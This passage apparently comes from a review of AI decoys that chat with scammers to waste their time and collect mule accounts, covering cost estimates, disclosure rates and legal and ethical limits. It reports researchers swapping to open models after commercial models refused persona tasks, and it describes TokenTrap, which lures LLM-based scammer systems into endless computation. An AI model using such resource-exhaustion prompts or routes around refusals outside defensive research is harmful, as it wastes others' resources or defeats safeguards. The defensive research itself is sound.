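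Hobbyists have baited scammers by hand for years, often on video. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) cites cases in which they helped police take down scam operations, but notes that their wider effect is hard to measure. The first automated decoys used fixed responses. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes "Lenny", which stalled phone scammers with repeated recordings, and Re:Scam, which answered emails from templates. Language models let a decoy respond to what the scammer writes.

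### From first contact to a reported account

In *ScamChatBot*, Acharya, Sautter and colleagues (2024) attracted scammers by posting 19,001 messages on X over 101 days, in which invented users complained of being locked out of a social media account or cryptocurrency wallet. About 11,800 suspected scam accounts replied with offers of help. The researchers' chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, then held conversations with 450 scammers by email, Instagram and direct message on X.

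Romance-baiting scammers choose their own targets, so a decoy has to wait for a scammer to make contact. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) presents CHATTERBOX, a system built at UC San Diego that runs social media accounts for 37 invented people. The accounts like and repost popular content until a scammer writes to them.

The decoy then has to remain believable for weeks. Each CHATTERBOX persona has a fixed age, job, family and financial situation. The software also adds the persona's local time to every message, because without it the model wrote "good morning" in the evening. Scammers asked for a selfie in 20% of conversations, so each persona has a set of AI-generated photos, which the system sends only after a person approves.

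Because of their safeguards, OpenAI's commercial models often refused to give out invented personal details or follow the scammer's requests. Their long replies also led some scammers to ask whether they were talking to an AI. The team therefore switched to two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V3 and later Kimi K2.

The decoy obtains the scammer's payment details by agreeing to pay and then pretending to have trouble doing so. Acharya and colleagues' chatbot would say that a PayPal transfer had failed and ask for another method, repeating this until the scammer had no more to offer. CHATTERBOX refuses gift cards because bank and cryptocurrency transfers are easier to trace.

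Finally, the details that decoys collect disrupt scams only if someone acts on them. Acharya and colleagues gave PayPal 743 email addresses, of which 163 belonged to PayPal accounts. PayPal linked about 41% of the accounts to fraud or other risks, and blocked 33 that behaved alike. X confirmed abuse by more than 80% of the accounts the team reported, then followed links from them to find and act on over 3 million others. That total includes spam and bots as well as scams, but it suggests that a decoy's report on one account can lead to action against many more.

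### How often scammers give their details away

Siadati and colleagues analysed a much larger deployment, in which a company's decoys emailed 2,638 addresses that had previously sent scams. Over five months the two sides exchanged 18,797 messages. In 466 of the conversations, the scammer disclosed a mule account. The paper's headline disclosure rate of about 32% leaves out the addresses that never replied, and the paper counts those in two different ways:

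| Conversations counted | Number | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Every address contacted | 2,638 | 17.7% |
| Those left after removing 1,170 that didn't reply | 1,468 | 31.7% |
| Those the paper lists as having a reply | 1,285 | 36.3% |

The 17.7% is the better guide to how much a new batch of addresses would yield. It partly reflects stale data, since about half of the addresses that didn't reply were already inactive. The 466 disclosures may include duplicate accounts, because a scammer can give the same account to several targets.

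The paper's other headline figure, a "human acceptance rate" of about 70%, is the share of AI drafts that the company's staff sent unchanged, though it is easy to misread as the share of scammers who believed the decoy was human. The figure comes from a 34-day phase in which staff could edit the drafts and sent 1,905 of 2,760 without changes.

Editing made little difference to how often scammers disclosed an account. The rate was 17.3% of all addresses in the editing phase and 17.8% in the other 120 days, when staff checked the drafts for safety but sent them as written. Disclosures came sooner with editing, after 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9, but the editing phase was shorter and may have ended before some slower conversations led to a disclosure.

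Romance-baiting scammers are much slower to reveal an account. In CHATTERBOX's seven-week trial in 2025, 4,725 scam accounts made contact and the system engaged 568 of them. Conversations with at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest lasted 46 days. Only 2.9% included a cryptocurrency address and 3.7% an account on the payment service Cash App, typically after 70 messages or more. A decoy could therefore have protected Joan only if its conversation had begun before hers or moved faster.

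Scammers in the trial asked to switch platforms in 63% of conversations, and typically first mentioned another app after 11 messages. WhatsApp accounted for 54% of these requests, Telegram for 19% and Signal for 9%. CHATTERBOX could follow them only to WhatsApp, so it made excuses about the other apps, such as a forgotten password or a phone with no free storage, and many scammers accepted them. It also asked for the scammer's number first, which gave the researchers another contact detail.

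About a third of the conversations moved to WhatsApp. These had a median of 55 to 73 messages, compared with about 20 for the rest, and 7.7% of them produced a cryptocurrency address. The move may not have caused the difference, since a scammer who is losing interest is less likely to suggest it. But a decoy that couldn't change apps would miss most of the payment details.

### Which side pays more for a conversation?

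CHATTERBOX's language model cost $72.61 in one month. If that month was typical of the whole trial, the model cost about $0.20 per scammer engaged. People must also approve the first ten replies in every conversation and check regularly after that. If this takes two minutes per scammer at $15 an hour, the total cost rises to about $0.70 per scammer.

On the other side, scammers wrote about two-thirds of the messages, or 30 in an average conversation. Suppose each takes a minute of labour at $2 an hour, and that chatting to real people for an hour brings in $20. Suppose also that one decoy conversation in 20 leads a bank to close an account that costs $200 to replace. For the automated scammer, the computing cost below is a tenth of the labour cost, in line with the estimate in *Cheap Date?*

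| Cost per conversation | Human scammer | Automated scammer |
|---|---|---|
| To the defender: model and supervision | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| To the scammer: labour or computing | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| To the scammer: lost income from other targets | $10.00 | $0.00 |
| To the scammer: replacing closed accounts | $10.00 | $10.00 |

Wasting a human scammer's time works mainly because the scammer could have been talking to someone else. An automated scammer can start another copy of the program, so a decoy doesn't stop it from reaching other people, and the defender spends $0.70 to waste $0.10 of the scammer's money. Getting account details from either kind of scammer is useful only if a bank acts on them.

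The zero in the table is too low if a person still handles the final stage, as insiders told Gressel and colleagues. A decoy that reaches that stage takes up the time of one of the operation's more skilled staff.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models the fully automated case as a game. The scammer starts each conversation with an estimate of how likely the other party is to be a decoy, updates it after every reply, and decides whether to continue, test the target or leave. In the model's units, the scammer gains 100 from a payment, loses 5 for each turn with a decoy, and loses 20 for giving up.

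With decoys in 30% of conversations, the scammer gains an average of 52.9 from a real victim and loses 32.3 to a decoy. If those averages stayed fixed, the scammer would break even when the share of decoys, ρ, satisfied

(1 − ρ) × 52.9 = ρ × 32.3

which gives ρ = 62%. In the full model, where both sides adjust their strategies, scamming stops paying at between 55% and 60%.

This would take many decoys, but fewer than it sounds, because most people don't reply to scammers. If one person in 50 answers a wrong-number text and every decoy does, defenders would need about 2.4 decoys for every 100 people the scammers contact, or 1.2 million decoys in a country with 50 million phone numbers.

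In the model, cutting the scammer's cost per turn to one eighth raised its average earnings from 29 to 40. The scammer also stopped leaving suspicious conversations, so the share of decoys that obtained account details rose from 22% to 32%. As in the simpler calculation, automation makes wasting scammers' time less effective, but scammers still risk losing their accounts, perhaps more than before.

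The scammer did best when it reached eight times as many people with the same number of decoys among them. Its average earnings nearly doubled, to 52, and it held 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077 before decoys had exposed all 50 of its accounts.

Decoys also face a trade-off over how hard to press scammers for account details. When scammers were poor at spotting decoys, the decoys that pressed got these details in 23% of conversations, compared with 10% for cautious ones. A modest improvement in scammers' ability to spot decoys removed nearly all of that advantage.

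Satyam and colleagues present these thresholds as properties of their model, not forecasts. They fitted two of the costs to data from the email deployment and assumed most of the rest. In the model, the scammer can't replace an exposed account, whereas real gangs recruit new mules. Siadati works for Cybera, a company that develops this kind of defence, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Making an automated scammer waste computation

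A decoy could instead try to make each of the scammer's replies more expensive. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes TokenTrap, a defence against scammers that are language models. The defender sends a short, harmless request that leads the model into long and useless work. In the paper's tests, this work was a mathematical task that the model could keep revising but never finish.

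Their cost model counts the tokens that the scammer's system reads and writes:

T = Σᵣ Σⱼ (Pᵣⱼ + Cᵣⱼ)

In this formula, r is the round of conversation, and j is one of the model's roles, such as a worker or a reviewer. P is the number of tokens that role reads in that round, and C is the number it writes. The total can grow because the system rereads a conversation history that keeps getting longer, or because one message triggers several roles.

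The researchers tested three arrangements for 50 rounds each, and compared them with a single short reply and with an ordinary 50-round chat that kept its full history:

| Scammer's system | Tokens used | Compared with one reply | Compared with an ordinary 50-round chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model revising its own work | 1,333,546 | 2,487 times | 1.02 times |
| A supervisor, two workers and a reviewer | 866,520 | 1,616 times | 0.67 times |
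| Three equal models that must agree | 304,447 | 568 times | 0.23 times |

The large multiples in token use come mostly from comparing 50 rounds with a single round. Compared with a chat of the same length, TokenTrap used about the same number of tokens in one arrangement and fewer in the other two, so a decoy that simply keeps talking may work as well.

The waste also depended on roles that the researchers controlled. When they replaced the reviewer that always rejected the work with a cooperative one, or made the equivalent change in the other arrangements, token use fell by about 99% and the work ended within two rounds. A real defender can't choose the instructions in a scammer's system, and the scammer can instruct that system to ignore mathematics or stop after a set number of turns.

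At the prices Spokoyny and colleagues paid for Kimi K2, even the most expensive run, at 1.33 million tokens, would cost only $0.80 to $3.33, depending on the mix of input and output tokens.

Xing and colleagues didn't test TokenTrap on real criminals. They ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single graphics card, and they acknowledge that their results don't show that fewer scams would succeed. If a scammer used a stolen account with an AI company, the account's owner would get the bill.

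### Coerced workers, mistaken targets and the law

The scammer whose time a decoy wastes may be a trafficking victim who faces punishment for poor results. After CHATTERBOX had kept one scammer talking for 28 days without installing a trading app, the scammer wrote "I'm very worried about you". The message may have been scripted, or the scammer may have been worried about missing a target. The university's ethics board judged the risk to participants minimal, but nobody has measured what happens to workers who spend weeks on decoys. This is a reason to prefer decoys that seek account details, because they can stop once they have the details, whereas decoys meant to waste time try to keep the conversation going.

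A decoy can also deceive an honest person. CHATTERBOX never writes first and never revives a conversation the other person has dropped, and its staff end any chat that isn't clearly a scam. Acharya and colleagues excluded verified accounts and official support services, then checked 45 conversations by hand and found no legitimate users. With a sample that small, the true share of legitimate users could be as high as about 7%.

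Mistakes about accounts could do more damage. A mule may not know the money is stolen, and a scammer who recognises a decoy could give it an innocent person's account number, hoping a bank will freeze the account. A bank should therefore treat a decoy's report as a reason to examine the account, not as proof.

The law limits how far a decoy can go. Siadati and colleagues cite guidance that operators should avoid entrapment, protect privacy and set clear boundaries. Rules on recording calls and impersonation differ between countries, and some countries might treat a system like TokenTrap as an attack because it deliberately uses up someone else's computing resources. Decoys can also conflict with platforms' rules. CHATTERBOX gave each persona its own home internet address to avoid bans. A platform looking for scammers would have good reason to suspect a group of new accounts with AI-generated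 photos.

### Do victims lose less?

The largest figures come from Apate, an Australian company whose bots take calls and answer messages for phone companies and banks. Apate says its bots have held 2.5 million conversations and wasted 17 years of scammers' time, or about three and a half minutes per conversation, according to Lacsina in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*. In a pilot with the phone company TPG Telecom, the bots took more than 280,000 calls and used up more than 100 days, or roughly half a minute per call, according to a case study by the mobile industry body GSMA, cited by 张 in *假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！把“反诈”做成一门生意，这家“奇葩”公司把骗子整不会了*.

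According to the same case study, the system identified scam traffic with 98% accuracy. If that means 2% of the diverted calls were genuine, about 5,600 genuine callers reached a bot.

The account details Apate collects from scammers may be more useful than the scammers' time it wastes. Commonwealth Bank of Australia feeds these details into its fraud controls almost immediately, and its customers' scam losses in the first half of 2025 were 76% below their peak in the second half of 2022. But the bank introduced several other protections in that period, so, as 张 points out, the fall can't be credited to Apate alone.

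None of the trials described here measured victims' losses. Siadati and colleagues passed account details to banks and the authorities but counted disclosures, not closed accounts or stopped payments. CHATTERBOX was built to collect transcripts for research. A bank could provide some of the missing evidence by recording, for each account a decoy reports, whether it already suspected the account, how quickly it acted and how much money it stopped from reaching the account.
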